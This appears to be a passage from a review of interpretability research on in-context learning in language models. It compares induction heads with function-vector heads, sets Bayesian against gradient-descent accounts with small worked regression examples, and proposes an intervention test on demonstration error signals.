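A gradient step and a plain copying head differ once the model already has a prediction, because a gradient step depends on the remaining error. If the model is already certain that "York" follows "New", a gradient step on another "New York" in the prompt should add nothing, whereas a plain copying head would promote "York" just as strongly as before. One could test this by holding the head's attention pattern fixed and comparing its output for expected and unexpected continuations, which ablating the head doesn't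 do.

### Which heads matter in larger models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They selected the function-vector heads by the method of Todd and colleagues. For each ablation, they replaced the outputs of up to 20 per cent of the heads with their averages over the task data, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt.

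Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. The two groups hardly overlap, but their scores are correlated, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations while keeping the heads that scored in the top 2 per cent for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it considerably.

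The result was different with the measure used in the older work, which is how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones in ordinary text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did. The studies therefore disagree partly because they use the term "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

The selection methods also favour function-vector heads in the accuracy test. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads because they helped restore correct answers in prompts with demonstrations, but chose induction heads by their attention to repeated random tokens. They used separate tasks for selecting heads and for most of the evaluation, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

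In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and accuracy on prompts with demonstrations began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000, so they can't explain the early improvement. Many of them had been induction heads earlier in training.

Other studies limit how far the result extends:

- *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. Removing random heads had little effect.
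- *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds, in models with three billion parameters, that function-vector heads matter more for tasks with demonstrations. The damage from removing induction heads grows with the token's position in the text, and in two of the three models it eventually exceeds the damage from removing function-vector heads.
- *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects function-vector heads by how far their outputs deviate from an expected average. On one language task, only two of its ten heads matched those selected by the earlier method.
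- *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) cites work by Bansal and colleagues on a model with 66 billion parameters, which lost little accuracy when they removed up to 70 per cent of its attention heads. The heads that mattered only partly overlapped with induction heads.

If many heads can do the same job, the effect of removing one group understates that group's normal contribution, and different methods can produce different lists of important heads.

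The gradient descent claim depends more on what the function-vector heads attend to than on how many there are. Todd and colleagues found that these heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' answers, which a weighted sum of the labels requires. But in the regression construction, each label's weight depends on the similarity between its input and the query. A function vector is averaged over many queries, so it loses this dependence, but it still triggers the task. So for simple tasks, much of the effect doesn't need the part of the calculation that makes a gradient step specific to the query.

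### Bayesian inference as another level of description

A different account describes in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. Pretraining gives the model expectations about which tasks occur in text, and the demonstrations change how probable each task is:

$$P(\text{task}\mid\text{demonstrations}) \propto P(\text{task})\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{task}).$$

Suppose the antonym and synonym tasks are equally likely at first, and "cold" follows "hot" with probability 0.5 under the antonym task and 0.01 under the synonym task. After the single example "hot, cold", the antonym task has a probability of 98 per cent. A function vector could be the model's representation of that conclusion.

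Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed this account in 2021. According to *A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research*, they showed that models trained on synthetic text from a mixture of hidden processes develop in-context learning. Critics objected that the assumptions were contrived and the data did not resemble natural language.

The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts need not conflict, because Bayesian inference specifies which conclusion follows from the evidence, while gradient descent is a procedure that may reach it. In the running regression example, suppose that the slope has a normal prior centred on zero and that the noise variance is five times the prior variance. Given the pairs $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the Bayesian estimate of the slope is

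$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4}{1^2 + 2^2 + 5} = 1,$$

which is also the result of one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 0.2. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell whether the model had taken the step or calculated the fraction directly.

In *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) assume that the model finds the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. They prove that the model's expected excess error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. This result does not depend on how the model finds those parameters, which could be by gradient descent or another method.

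The accounts do conflict if the Bayesian version allows only tasks the model learnt in pretraining. Demonstrations could then select a known task but not teach a new one, whereas gradient descent on an implicit model could fit a mapping the model had never encountered. The nonsense-word test would help decide between these two accounts, but it would not count against a Bayesian account that allows a broader range of tasks.

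### Changing a quantity that gradient descent predicts

A more direct test would change a quantity that only the gradient descent account requires, such as the error on a demonstration, which is the difference between its label and the model's current prediction. In the small regression models, researchers know where this error should be. In a language model, they would first have to find a part of the demonstration's internal state that tracks it. They could then alter that part without changing the prompt's text.

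If the error signal for demonstration $i$ changes by $\delta$, one step of gradient descent on a linear model predicts that the answer to a query $x$ will change by

$$\delta\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

In the running example, raising the error signal for the pair $(2, 4)$ by 0.1 should raise the prediction by 0.6 for $x = 3$ and by 0.2 for $x = 1$, and lower it by 0.2 for $x = -1$. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if the demonstrations only identified a familiar task. To run this test on a language model, researchers would need to replace the dot product with a suitable measure of similarity between inputs. They would have to choose that measure before the intervention, because afterwards they could choose one to fit almost any result.

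The head and vector studies described here did not run this test. They selected heads by their attention patterns or their effect on the answers, and inserted recorded or averaged activations. Dong and colleagues tested a consequence of the gradient descent account, but did not change an error inside a language model. Kaneko and Baldwin came closer when they weakened the heads that followed the examples' scores, but those scores were written in the prompt. An error signal would be more informative because the model would have to compute it by comparing each label with its own prediction.
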